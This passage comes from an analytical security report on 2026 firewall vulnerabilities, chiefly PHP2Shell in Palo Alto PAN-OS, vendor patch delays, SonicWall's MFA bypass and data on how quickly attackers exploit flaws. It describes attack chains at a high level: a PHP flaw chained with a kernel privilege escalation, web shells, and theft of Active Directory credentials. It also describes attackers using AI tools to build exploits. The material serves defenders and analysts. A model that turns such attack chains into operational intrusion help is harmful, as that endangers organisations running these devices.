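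The vendor also has to do more than install the new PHP. The PHP project released fixes for version 8.2 and later. Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes attacks on a large vendor's firewalls, almost certainly those of Palo Alto Networks, and reports that they ran PHP 8.0.30 or, in an older branch, 7.4.33. The PHP project no longer supports either version, so the vendor has to adapt the fix to old code or move to a newer PHP, which could break the firewalls' management pages. OffSeq notes that source-code fixes already existed for some older versions, which gave vendors a starting point.

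Palo Alto Networks had to release the fix in 20 versions of PAN-OS across five branches.

### How long each vendor took

On 21 October, Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-109618 Impact of Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) listed all versions of PAN-OS and Panorama as affected and gave no date for a fix. There was still no fix the next day, according to Zorz's *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* (2026). Security NEXT's *「PHP2Shell」「HTTP2Shell」のいずれも影響* (2026) reports that by 26 October fixes were out for only some releases in three of the five branches.

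The table counts days from PHP's own release on 21 October. The status of the last PAN-OS releases comes from The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026). The status of the other vendors comes from ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall’s Worst Bugs Aren’t Even Its Vendor’s Code* (2026).

| Vendor and product | State of the fix | Days after PHP's fix |
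|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks, some of PAN-OS 10.2, 11.1 and 11.2 | Available by 26 October | 1 to 5 |
| Palo Alto Networks, PAN-OS 12.1.7 and 12.2.4 | Available between 26 and 29 October | 5 to 8 |
| Palo Alto Networks, PAN-OS 10.2.10 and 12.1.4 | Planned for 29 October | 8 |
| Palo Alto Networks, PAN-OS 10.2.7, 11.1.7, 11.2.4 and 12.1.10 | Planned for 30 October | 9 |
| Fortinet, affected products | Partial or missing on 20 November | At least 30 for some |
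| Juniper, Lenovo, HPE, Netgear, HP and Siemens, affected products | Partial or missing on 20 November | At least 30 for some |

Patching 20 versions of a firewall's operating system in nine days is quick, and most of the other vendors took much longer. But CISA had added PHP2Shell to the KEV catalogue on 26 October and given federal agencies until 29 October to act. Agencies running the four releases in the table's fourth row could not patch by then, so they had to cut off access to the management pages or switch the device off.

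As of 22 October, Fortinet had cleared 12 products, including FortiOS, and was still checking 12 others, such as FortiSIEM. Cisco was checking 31 products and services and had not yet confirmed that any was vulnerable. Customers of both companies therefore faced an earlier delay, waiting to learn whether their devices contained the flaw.

### What customers could do in the meantime

Closing a firewall's management pages to the internet is much less disruptive than shutting down a website, because the firewall keeps filtering traffic and administrators can still log in from inside the network. Palo Alto Networks had long advised this, and on 21 October it repeated that restricting access to trusted internal addresses minimised the risk.

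The company also offered virtual patches, which are rules that protect web servers behind the firewall. Customers with its Frontier Virtual Patching service on PAN-OS 12.2.4 got one late on 20 October, California time, several hours before PHP released the fix. Other customers of its threat-prevention service were due to get theirs on 21 October. Protecting the firewall's own management port was harder. Palo Alto Networks told customers still waiting for a fix to route management traffic through one of the ports that handle ordinary network traffic, which suggests that the firewall does not normally inspect what arrives at the management port.

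The advisory's severity rating may have given customers too little reason to hurry. Palo Alto Networks scored the flaws at 8.7 and called the urgency moderate. To calculate the score, the company assumed that an attacker could make the device unavailable but could not read or change anything on it, although it stated in the same advisory that the flaws let attackers run code. Within three days, attackers were running code on firewalls.

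### The attacks on 25 servers

By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. More serious attacks had already taken place. On 25 October, researchers at the Israeli security company Dream found the tools, target lists and logs of an attacker who had taken over 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

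Greig (2026) says in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that 24 firewalls were compromised and that most of the attacks took place on 23 and 24 October. The remaining server may not have been a firewall, but neither source explains the difference.

PHP2Shell alone did not give the attacker full control, because PHP runs under an account with few rights. The attacker also used a second flaw, Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300), in the kernel, the core of the firewall's Linux operating system. Fragnesia lets a program with limited rights take over the whole machine. An attacker must already be able to run programs on the device to use it, so it may have looked like a minor problem for a firewall. Klarich had warned about this kind of chain of flaws in May.

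The attacker used a Chinese search engine for internet devices to find about 19,000 exposed firewalls, then narrowed these to about 5,000, and then by country and software version to 240. The attacker took control of roughly one in ten of those 240.

On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attacker left only a web shell, a hidden page that lets someone return and run commands. The other two belonged to an organisation linked to the US government. From those two firewalls, the attacker moved to Active Directory, the system that holds an organisation's user accounts, and collected passwords, private keys and a map of the network. When Dream published its report on 26 October, it thought the attacker probably still had access.

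Dream did not name the firewall vendor. On 28 October, Palo Alto Networks confirmed attacks through PHP2Shell on management pages exposed to the internet. The Hacker News suggested that the events were related, citing the timing and the absence of similar reports from other security vendors. In November, Palo Alto Networks confirmed that attackers had also used Fragnesia on its firewalls, which leaves little doubt about the connection.

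### Why firewalls fell and WordPress sites did not

*PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported that by 30 October attackers had taken over Palo Alto Networks firewalls but no sites running the publishing program WordPress. This is surprising at first, because the article puts the number of potentially affected systems on the internet at more than 22.6 million, and only a small share can have been firewalls.

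This is probably because an exploit for a memory-safety bug often depends on exactly where the program keeps things in memory, which differs between builds. Websites run many combinations of PHP versions, operating systems and settings, but all firewalls with the same PAN-OS release contain the same build of PHP. An attacker can therefore prepare an exploit once and use it on every customer with that release.

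The files Dream recovered fit this explanation. They contained separate profiles for 11 firewall versions, only one of which the attacker had fully tested on a running copy. Uniform firmware, which makes a vendor's product easier to support, also made the attacker's work worthwhile.

### How much did AI help the attacker?

*Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) describes these as AI-assisted attacks by a China-linked group. The evidence for AI assistance is suggestive. The attacker had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had set up a hacking program to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Dream had no direct evidence that any of these tools wrote the exploit, but inferred AI's involvement from the structure and comments of about 40 scripts. Dream sells AI security products and used one in the investigation, so it has a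 reason to stress AI's role.

The attribution to China is based on the use of Chinese language, known Chinese tools and the Chinese AI models DeepSeek and Kimi. The models are weak evidence because people in other countries also use them. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, gave the attribution some further support when he said the report seemed to describe a known Chinese group that specialises in firewalls, VPN gateways and similar devices.

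The speed of the attacks is another possible clue. The main attacks came only four days after the first rumours, and the exploit was not a copy of any public one, which fits Fortinet's warning that attackers with AI can build an exploit in days. However, Dream's timeline starts with the attacker's preparations on 8 October, 11 days before the rumours. If those preparations included work on PHP, the attacker had found the flaws independently or learned of them from someone who knew. But the preparations may just as well have been renting servers and installing tools.

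### Before the fix or after it

The main dates fall in this order.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif reports the problem to PHP |
| 19 October | Rumours start |
| 20 October | First exploit-like requests reach OffSeq's decoys |
| 21 October | PHP releases its fixes |
| 23–24 October | Most of the attacks that Dream found |
| 26 October | Only some PAN-OS releases have a fix |
| 28 October | Palo Alto Networks confirms attacks; CISA lists Fragnesia |
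| 30 October | Planned date for the last PAN-OS fixes for PHP2Shell |
| 24 November | Palo Alto Networks announces PAN-OS fixes for Fragnesia |

PHP had released a fix two days before the attacks of 23 and 24 October, so the flaw was an n-day for people running web servers, but for many firewall owners these were in effect zero-day attacks. The 12.1 and 12.2 branches of PAN-OS certainly had no fix yet. The first fixes for the older branches came out between 22 and 26 October, so a few victims may have had a day or two to install one. Customers' delays in installing patches can therefore explain very little of this damage.

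GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, had counted at least six successful uses of PHP2Shell by 29 October, but Greig does not say what kinds of systems they hit. ThreatRoundup warns that a backdoor can survive the update, so a customer who installed the new firmware on 30 October could still have a web shell on the firewall from an earlier intrusion.

Check Point's firewalls also contained PHP. Attackers combined PHP2Shell with a flaw in Check Point's own software, CVE-2026-123039, to gain full control of the devices and keep it. Check Point says attackers have used the second flaw since late October, and CISA listed it on 13 November. Some of the intruders then wiped VMware ESXi hosts. Each host runs many virtual machines, so wiping one can destroy dozens of an organisation's servers at once.

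ThreatRoundup does not give dates for Check Point's PHP2Shell fix or the individual intrusions, so it's unclear how many victims could have installed the fix in time. The damage differed from that in Dream's report. Spies try to stay unnoticed, so an organisation may not discover a web shell on its firewall for months, whereas it will notice immediately if its servers disappear.

### The longer wait for the Fragnesia fix

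CISA gave federal agencies until 31 October to fix Fragnesia. Palo Alto Networks published its bulletin on the PAN-OS fixes on 24 November, California time, 27 days after CISA listed the flaw and a month after the attacks Dream found. The Hacker News had written about Fragnesia in May, so the flaw had been public for roughly six months when the bulletin came out.

The practical risk during November was smaller than these dates suggest. Palo Alto Networks says the only known way to use Fragnesia on its firewalls is to break in through PHP2Shell first, and that customers with the October fixes are protected. Fixing PHP2Shell first was reasonable, but that protection would fail if someone found another way to run code on the device. If the company had fixed Fragnesia in the summer, the attacker in October would have needed a different second flaw to get full control.

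The bulletin is labelled "Informational" and has no severity score. A customer who sorts advisories by severity could easily overlook it, although attackers had already used the flaw it covers to take over firewalls.

Meanwhile, the PHP project had found that its October fix was incomplete. On 19 November it released patches for seven more critical flaws, including a patch for what was left of PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Every vendor with PHP in its firmware, including several that had not finished the first update, now had to check whether the new flaws affected its products and, if so, build and test another update.

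### How often the exploited flaw is in someone else's code

InfraTrust, a monthly report by the security company Eclypsium, tracks advisories from makers of network devices and similar equipment. ThreatRoundup summarises the November edition, which covers 15 October to 19 November. In those five weeks, 23 vendors published 373 advisories on 3,880 vulnerabilities. Of these advisories, 38 addressed flaws in the KEV catalogue, and 33 of the 38 concerned third-party software inside the product, mainly PHP, the server software Node.js and the remote-login program OpenSSH.

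That is 87%, but it doesn't mean that 87% of attacks on such devices came through bundled software. One flaw in PHP leads to a separate advisory from every vendor that uses PHP, so the 33 advisories may cover only a handful of flaws. A flaw also enters the KEV catalogue if attackers have used it anywhere, so an advisory about PHP in a vendor's product counts towards the 33 even if nobody has attacked that product. The five weeks also included PHP2Shell, so they are a poor guide to an ordinary month.

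Most entries on InfraTrust's list of the most urgent fixes are flaws in a single vendor's product, so the 33 advisories are better evidence of how much repeated work one shared flaw creates. PHP's developers had to agree on a fix once, but each vendor then had to find out which of its products contained the code, adapt the fix and test it. Meanwhile, attackers could read about the flaw and target the vendors that were slowest to patch.

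## Flaws that attackers used before a fix existed

On 14 October 2026, a week before PHP released its fixes for PHP2Shell, CISA added a PAN-OS flaw, CVE-2026-0322, to its KEV catalogue. Attackers had begun exploiting it on customers' firewalls before Palo Alto Networks released a fix. About three weeks later, SonicWall fixed CVE-2026-19868, a flaw in its firewalls' VPN login that attackers had probably also exploited before the fix. Both flaws were in the vendors' own products, so neither company had to wait for an outside project to fix them.

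### A PAN-OS flaw that required a login

CVE-2026-0322 is in the firewall's management interface. *Palo Alto Networks раскрыла zero-day, через который атакующие получали root* (Antipov, 2026) reports that it is classed as code injection, a mistake that lets a user's input run as part of the program. An attacker with a valid account and network access to the interface could run any code as root, the account with full control of the device. The attack did not depend on unusual settings. The flaw also affected Panorama.

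Root access is useful even to an attacker who has stolen an administrator's password. An administrator can change the firewall's rules, but an attacker with root access can also alter the logs or install a hidden program.

Palo Alto Networks reported "very limited exploitation" and listed three internet addresses linked to the attempts (Markovic, 2026, *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products*). The company did not say who the victims were, how many there were, or when the first attack happened.

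Customers got fixes much faster than they had for the GlobalProtect flaw in May. All five branches of PAN-OS had a fixed version by 15 October, and only one release, 11.2.16, was still due that day. The 12.1 branch received three fixed versions. Palo Alto Networks had probably known about CVE-2026-0322 for at least several days, because it needed nine days to patch 20 versions against PHP2Shell. The company usually publishes advisories on the second Wednesday of the month, which was 14 October. If the fixes were ready earlier, keeping to the schedule left customers exposed for longer.

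CISA gave federal agencies until 17 October to address CVE-2026-0322. The company said there was no full workaround, but advised customers to restrict the management interface to trusted internal addresses. This restriction also made customers much safer when the PHP2Shell attacks on exposed management pages began nine days later. Customers who had only upgraded had to upgrade again, because versions such as 12.2.4 fixed CVE-2026-0322 but still contained the PHP flaws.

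### Why six months of scanning did not prevent the attacks

Palo Alto Networks had been scanning its code with AI since 7 April. It credits one of its employees, Suraj Siddharudh, with finding CVE-2026-0322. Siddharudh may have found the flaw while investigating an attack, or independently while attackers were already using it. The credit doesn't show whether AI was involved.

The scans may have missed the flaw. Even the best configuration in Galea Curmi and Wilde's test found only about 60% of the confirmed flaws. If three scans each found 60% of the flaws in PAN-OS independently, all three would miss about 6%. The real share would be higher, because similar models tend to miss the same flaws.

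The flaw affected all five branches, including the old 10.2 line, so it was probably already in the code when the first scan ran in April.

The scans may also not have covered that code properly. A scan can include a product and still skip parts of it, as may have happened with the copy of PHP inside PAN-OS. Outsiders can't tell whether the models skipped a part or analyzed it poorly. Palo Alto Networks would fix the first problem by scanning more code and the second by using better models or instructions.

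The company may also have found the flaw but not considered it urgent. A flaw that requires a login looks less serious. CVE-2026-0322 scored 8.6 once attacks were known, but like the GlobalProtect flaw, it would have scored lower before then. Still, the company published dozens of less serious flaws between June and September, so it probably didn't leave this one unfixed for five months. It is more plausible that the company found the flaw in September and scheduled the fix for October. In that case, the scan would have worked, but the fix would have come too late to prevent the attacks.

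Attackers may have known about the flaw before April. If so, even a perfect first scan would have come too late for some victims, but that wouldn't explain why customers still had no fix in September.

The evidence suggests that the models missed the flaw, either because they misread the code or because they never reached it. This evidence is not strong, since it rests mainly on how often scans miss flaws and on the company's habit of publishing minor ones. Palo Alto Networks could settle much of the question by publishing the date of Siddharudh's report.

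A Cisco flaw that CISA listed on the same day shows that finding a flaw internally may not prevent attacks. CVE-2026-76519 let an attacker take control of Cisco's Secure Email Gateway by sending an email with a specially made attachment through it. Markovic reports that Cisco found the flaw during internal security scanning and learned in October that attackers were using it. Cisco is a Glasswing partner, but the scanning may have used older tools. Either the attackers found the flaw independently or they worked it out from what Cisco published.

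### A SonicWall login that skipped the second check

Many organisations set up their VPN gateway to pass each login to an identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, using a standard called SAML. The provider checks the password and then asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code or a prompt on the user's phone. This multi-factor authentication is supposed to make a stolen password useless on its own.

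CVE-2026-19868 let some users bypass the identity provider. Suppose a hospital requires SAML for its VPN, but its SonicWall firewall also has a few accounts with ordinary passwords. The firewall should refuse these accounts on the VPN, but the flaw may allow someone with one of those passwords to log in without the second check. Zorz (2026), in *Exploited SonicWall SSL-VPN flaw lets attackers bypass SAML-enforced MFA (CVE-2026-19868)*, notes that the attacker first needs working credentials, but that stolen VPN credentials are easy to obtain.

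The SonicWall flaw is a logic bug, like the GlobalProtect flaw, so a language model would be more likely than a fuzzer to find it. But SonicWall has not reported AI scan results that would show whether a model ever scanned the code, so the case can't count as a failure of AI scanning.

Ryan Harris of the IT services provider Electronic Office reported the flaw. Such providers often manage firewalls for many customers, so Harris may have noticed a suspicious login at one of them. But SonicWall said only that it had investigated a report "indicating potential exploitation", and shared no details of the attacks.

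Other organisations used firmer language. CISA cited evidence of active exploitation when it listed the flaw on 6 November. FORSMILE's *【緊急】SonicWall SonicOS CVE-2026-19868* (2026) quotes a Canadian government notice from the same day, which says SonicWall had indicated that the flaw was exploited. All three statements may come from the same report, so they shouldn't be counted as separate confirmations.

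The Canadian notice also differed from SonicWall's catalogue entry on which versions were vulnerable. The entry includes version 8.2.2-8015, but the notice lists only earlier versions. An administrator running that version who read only the notice could have wrongly concluded that they didn't need to update.

The table compares the two flaws.

| | CVE-2026-0322 | CVE-2026-19868 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | PAN-OS and Panorama | SonicWall firewalls with SAML for the VPN |
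| Kind of bug | Code injection | Logic bug in the login |
| What the attacker needs | An account and access to the management interface | A password for another login method |
| Who found the flaw | A Palo Alto Networks employee | An employee of an IT services provider |
| Who noticed the attacks | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Earliest known use | No date given | No date given |
| Fix available | By 14 October for most releases | By 6 November |
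| Number of victims | Not disclosed; "very limited" | Unknown |
| Deadline for US agencies | 17 October | 20 November |

CISA's deadlines depend on what an attacker gains. CVE-2026-0322 gives full control of a firewall, so it qualifies for the three-day deadline. CISA judged that attackers could not automate the SonicWall attack and that its technical impact was only partial, so agencies had 14 days. That is a long time for a flaw already under attack, especially since SonicWall listed no workaround. Lee (2026), in *Weekly Security Brief*, notes that the catalogue lists ransomware use of the flaw as unknown.

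Ransomware groups would have an obvious use for it. Zorz recalls that people working with the Akira ransomware group broke into SonicWall firewalls in 2025 even though the victims used one-time codes. Earlier in 2026, the security company ReliaQuest saw attackers use another flaw, CVE-2024-12802, to get past multi-factor authentication on SonicWall VPNs.

### Do attackers find zero-days with AI?

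In the clearest case, Google announced on 11 May that it had identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. This was the first such case Google had identified, according to its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. The attacker planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google found it and "may have prevented" the attack.

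Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) describes the target, which was not a firewall, as a widely used open-source tool for system administration. The exploit, a Python script, bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication. Google withheld the tool's name.

The flaw was a mistaken assumption about trust written into the program, according to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*. For example, a developer might write a login page that skips the second check for any request marked as internal, assuming that outsiders can't add the mark. The SonicWall flaw has a similar effect, so a criminal with a language model could plausibly find something like it. But so few details of the SonicWall and PAN-OS attacks are public that outsiders can't tell whether AI played any part in them.

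Google probably inferred that AI was involved from the exploit itself and from whatever else it knew about the group. An AI company can read the requests that an attacker sent to its own model, which is very good evidence, but Google did not believe the attacker had used its Gemini model, and it did not identify another. The style of a script can be a good sign that a model wrote it, but a person may still have found the flaw and asked the model only for the code. Expert Insights reports that the criminals used AI both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, but the evidence that AI wrote the code is probably stronger than the evidence that it found the flaw.

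The attacker probably used a public model, because only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos at the time. If so, criminals had a zero-day developed with public AI two days before Klarich forecast in May that such exploits would become the norm. A single case doesn't show that they are the norm, but it is consistent with Forescout's results with public models.

State-backed groups from China, North Korea and Russia were also using AI for vulnerability research, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. Such research can range from asking a chatbot to explain an old flaw to searching a firewall's firmware for new ones, so this does not show that any of these groups found a zero-day with AI.

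Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a shift from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use. It draws on break-in investigations by Google's Mandiant staff, on Gemini and on the group's own research. Google therefore sees attackers who use its model or attack its customers much better than it sees others. Google also sells both AI and protection from attacks, though its statement that it "may have" prevented this attack is more cautious than some of the headlines.

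### Over 600 FortiGate firewalls without a new flaw

In 2026 Amazon's security researchers found that an attacker of limited skill had used AI to break into more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls. This is the largest documented campaign of this kind against firewalls. The attacker looked for management interfaces that anyone on the internet could reach and got in through weak credentials, not a zero-day.

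The attacker in Dream's PHP2Shell investigation took control of 24 firewalls with a difficult exploit. The FortiGate attacker reached about 25 times as many without such an exploit. Guessing passwords is old and simple, but doing it to hundreds of organisations and then using the access takes a lot of routine work, including writing scripts, sorting the results and understanding each victim's network. A language model can help with all of this, which matters most to an attacker who could not have done it alone.

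AI scanning by Fortinet would not have stopped these attacks, because the firewalls were working as designed when they accepted the passwords. Customers could have stopped them without waiting for a patch by blocking access to the management interface from the internet, choosing strong passwords and requiring a second factor. A vendor can help by shipping products with safer default settings.

The campaign also makes flaws that require a login look more serious. CVE-2026-0322 and CVE-2026-19868 both require credentials, which is a good reason to rank them below a flaw that requires none. But if AI helps attackers collect working passwords from hundreds of firewalls, that requirement protects fewer customers. An attacker who has guessed an administrator's weak password on an exposed PAN-OS firewall already meets both conditions for CVE-2026-0322.

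Google's case shows that criminals can probably develop a zero-day with AI, and Amazon's FortiGate case shows that AI has already helped with attacks on a large scale. So far there is much better evidence that AI makes ordinary attacks easier than that it gives attackers a stream of new flaws in security products. That may partly reflect what investigators can see.

### Why many zero-days go uncounted

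Any count of zero-days is a minimum, because a flaw is recorded as one only if somebody notices an attack, connects it to the flaw and reports it.

Attacks that use these two flaws are particularly hard to notice. When an attacker exploits CVE-2026-19868, the firewall records a successful login with a correct password. An administrator would have to notice that the user had not gone through the identity provider, and SonicWall published no signs of attack to search for. With CVE-2026-0322, the attacker gains root access and can delete the evidence.

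Palo Alto Networks published three internet addresses used in attacks, but these help only customers attacked from those addresses, and an attacker can easily rent others. The company also has rules that detect known versions of the attack, but it warned that they could miss variations. Antipov notes that the rules work only if the customer decrypts the traffic to the management interface. Many customers probably don't, so the company's report of "very limited exploitation" covers only the attacks it could see.

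The date of first use is even harder to establish. Suppose an attacker breaks into the hospital's firewall on 3 March and the vendor announces the flaw on 14 October. If the hospital keeps logs for 60 days, its records go back only to 15 August. An investigator could find the attacker's visits in September and conclude that the attacks began about a month before the fix, rather than seven. Other victims might have older logs, but many would not check them, and the vendor may learn the true date only after someone investigates a different break-in a year later.

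An attack using CVE-2026-0322 in March would show that somebody had found the flaw before the AI scans began, but if the first attack came in September, almost any explanation of what went wrong would still be possible.

Investigators are also more likely to catch an attacker who hits hundreds of organisations, or who leaves tools and logs on an open server, than an intelligence service that uses a zero-day on a few chosen targets. AI use is even harder to detect, because an attacker can run a model on their own computers to find a flaw, then write the exploit by hand. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers and simple uses of AI.

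The same problem affects the flaws that vendors appear to have found first. Klarich said in May that nobody was exploiting any of the flaws in the first batch found by AI, but the company could only know that it had seen no attacks. If an attacker had been quietly using one of those flaws, the fix would have ended the attacks without anyone learning about them. The flaw would then be recorded as one the vendor found first, although an attacker had found it earlier.

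## What the cases and the wider exploitation data show together

The table compares the main cases of 2026. The last column gives the earliest reported attack, so the actual first attack may have come sooner.

| Flaw | Who found it | Did AI find it? | Fix | Details | First known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalProtect, CVE-2026-0257 | Palo Alto Networks staff | Not stated, but more likely than not | 13 May for some versions, about 28 May for others | 13 May | 17 May |
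| PAN-OS, CVE-2026-0322 | A Palo Alto Networks employee | Not stated | By 14 October for most releases | 14 October | Before the fix, date unknown |
| PHP2Shell in PAN-OS | Calif and others; PHP's developers knew of one flaw in 2024 | With AI help | Between 22 and 30 October | 21 October, after a leak | About 23 October |
| Fortinet's October updates | Mostly Fortinet staff | Yes, for many of the flaws | By 22 October | 10 November | None reported |
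| SonicWall, CVE-2026-19868 | An employee of an IT services provider | Not stated | By 6 November | By 6 November | Probably before the fix, date unknown |

AI clearly helped find the flaws in only two of the five rows, PHP2Shell and Fortinet's updates. Of those two, attackers are known to have used only PHP2Shell.

The table can't show how often attackers find a flaw before the vendor does. Four of the five cases are included because attackers used the flaw, and a flaw that a vendor finds and fixes without ever seeing an attack gets no news coverage.

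Finding a vulnerability early does little to protect customers who have not installed the fix, as one more case shows. An AI research agent made by Hacktron found CVE-2026-1731, which let attackers run commands on BeyondTrust's remote-access products without logging in. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that one group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within seven days. GlobalProtect customers also had four days between disclosure and attack.

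### How many flaws attackers use

Most flaws are never exploited. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. New CVEs rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Markovic, but Google saw attackers use only about one in 431 of the flaws published that year.

At Google's average exploitation rate, a release of 98 flaws has about an 80% chance of containing none that attackers use, whatever the vendor does with the details. The chance was probably lower for Fortinet, because critical firewall flaws attract more interest than the average flaw. Even so, the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that withholding the details worked.

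Zero-days have become more common. Charrier and colleagues counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Google saw an average of 8 a month in 2025 and has seen an average of 11 a month so far in 2026, which would make about 130 for the whole year.

Attacks on n-days have grown faster than attacks on zero-days. Google recorded 141 attacked flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. If those totals include the zero-days, attackers went from exploiting about three new n-days a month to between six and seven, and more than half of the overall monthly increase came from flaws that already had a fix. Google thinks attackers may be using language models to study patches and announcements.

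Few of these figures report security products separately. In 2025, just over half of the zero-days that Google could link to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security appliances. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that attackers exploited flaws in security tools faster than flaws in most other kinds of software. That category includes Fortinet's FortiSIEM and Microsoft Defender, but Garrity counts firewalls and VPN gateways as edge devices.

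### Why the sources disagree

Recent figures for the time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack range from minus seven days to 80 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on break-ins investigated by Google's Mandiant staff. Garrity uses VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports Rapid7's figures for the third quarter of 2026, and Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives those for 2025.

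| Source | Flaws included | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Attacked flaws, 2025 | Release of the patch to first attack | Mean of −7 days |
| Pogorelec | High and critical severity, July to September 2026 | Disclosure to first attack | Mean of 3 days |
| Rapid7 | Attacked flaws, 2025 | Time until CISA lists the flaw | Median of 5 days, mean of 28.5 |
| Garrity | Flaws of any age, January to June 2026 | CVE publication to evidence of attacks | Median of 80 days |

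The mean can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers first used one flaw 90 days before its patch and four others 2, 3, 5 and 45 days after theirs, the mean would be −7 days and the median 3 days. Kutscher concludes from the mean that attackers routinely strike before a patch exists, but a few long-running espionage campaigns could produce the same number. The drop from a mean of 63 days in 2018, a figure reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, is more convincing than the negative value itself.

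VulnCheck's median is so much longer because its catalogue includes old flaws that attackers have only now started to use. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that 30% of the 495 flaws it added in the first half of 2026 had been public for more than a year. The share was 36% in 2025, and this drop partly explains why the median fell from 120 days to 80.

VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws attacked on or before the day their CVE appeared fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%. This may not contradict Google's growing number of zero-days, because a CVE can appear before or after a patch, so VulnCheck isn't quite counting zero-days. A third of its catalogue also consists of flaws in website publishing software, mostly WordPress plugins. The share in 2024 was about 23.6%, according to *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026), so 2025 may have been an unusual year.

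The two sources agree better on n-days. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded 75 flaws that attackers first used between one day and one month after publication, almost as many as the 80 in all of 2025. Patch diffing and published details help attackers most in that period after publication.

The number of flaws recorded as attacked varies between catalogues. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239 in its own catalogue and 82 in CISA's, while VulnCheck lists 495. VulnCheck's decoy systems recorded attacks on 61 of its 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

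OpenEMR, a free program for patients' medical records, is a recent example. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began using five of the program's flaws against VulnCheck's decoys within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers on 8 November. By 4 December CISA had listed none of them, so a hospital that patches only what CISA lists would have left all five open. VulnCheck and Flashpoint sell vulnerability data, so both benefit from showing that the free official list is incomplete, but anyone can check whether a flaw is on it.

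### How long customers take to install fixes

Organisations patched more slowly in 2025, according to Verizon figures reported by Help Net Security. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose to 43 days, from 32 the year before, and the share of flaws in CISA's catalogue that organisations fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%. Zou gives an unsourced average of 55 days, which is longer, but not drastically so.

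Owners have done somewhat better at fixing flaws in edge devices. SecurityWeek, citing Verizon's 2025 report, said owners fully fixed about 54% of the edge-device flaws studied, in a median of 32 days. Almost half remained at least partly open on devices that face the internet.

The delay in patching varies a great deal from one system to another. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon, which count each copy of a flaw on each machine. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the copies were still open, and about 9% looked likely to stay open indefinitely. The median time from detecting a copy to closing it was only nine days. Verizon's figure of 43 days is probably longer because an organisation has to deal with every copy before it has fully patched a flaw.

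Abbasi argues that defenders did not slow down. They closed more copies than in any earlier year, but the number they had to handle rose by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Qualys sells software that automates this work, so it has a reason to say that people can't keep up, but Verizon also blames the number of flaws.

Verizon's data end in October 2025, before vendors began the large AI scans, so the scans did not cause this decline. But if customers were already falling behind on patching, a scan that leads a vendor to publish 98 CVEs in a day will probably make at least some of them take even longer.

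### Why few records say whether AI found a flaw

CVE records have no standard field for AI involvement, so an entry that gives the source only as internal, like the one for GlobalProtect, doesn't show whether AI found the flaw. Markovic adds that cloud companies often fix flaws that AI finds in their own services without requesting a CVE.

Researchers therefore have to rely on credits. Garrity combined a list of flaws credited to Anthropic with one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative and got 1,061 flaws found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. Garrity compared this with an overall rate of 1.4% and concluded that flaws found with AI are no more likely to be attacked than others.

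That comparison probably understates the risk. The 1.4% is the number of flaws newly added to VulnCheck's catalogue divided by the CVEs published in the same six months, and many of the added flaws were years old. Flaws credited to AI are mostly recent, so attackers have had less time to use them. Without flaws more than a year old, the overall rate would have been about 1.0%. However, 14 cases are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

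There is also good reason to expect AI-found flaws to differ from others. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI found let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes this mainly to people using AI to scan important software, such as the code that separates ordinary users from administrators. A firewall vendor that scans its login code will find flaws that attackers want because it is searching code that attackers target.

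### Rediscovery

The value of finding a flaw first depends on how soon someone else would have found it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, used about 200 exploits from a private collection to estimate that outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection in a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), used bug records from browsers and other open-source software to estimate that 15% to 20% of flaws had a second finder within a year. Both estimates predate AI scanning.

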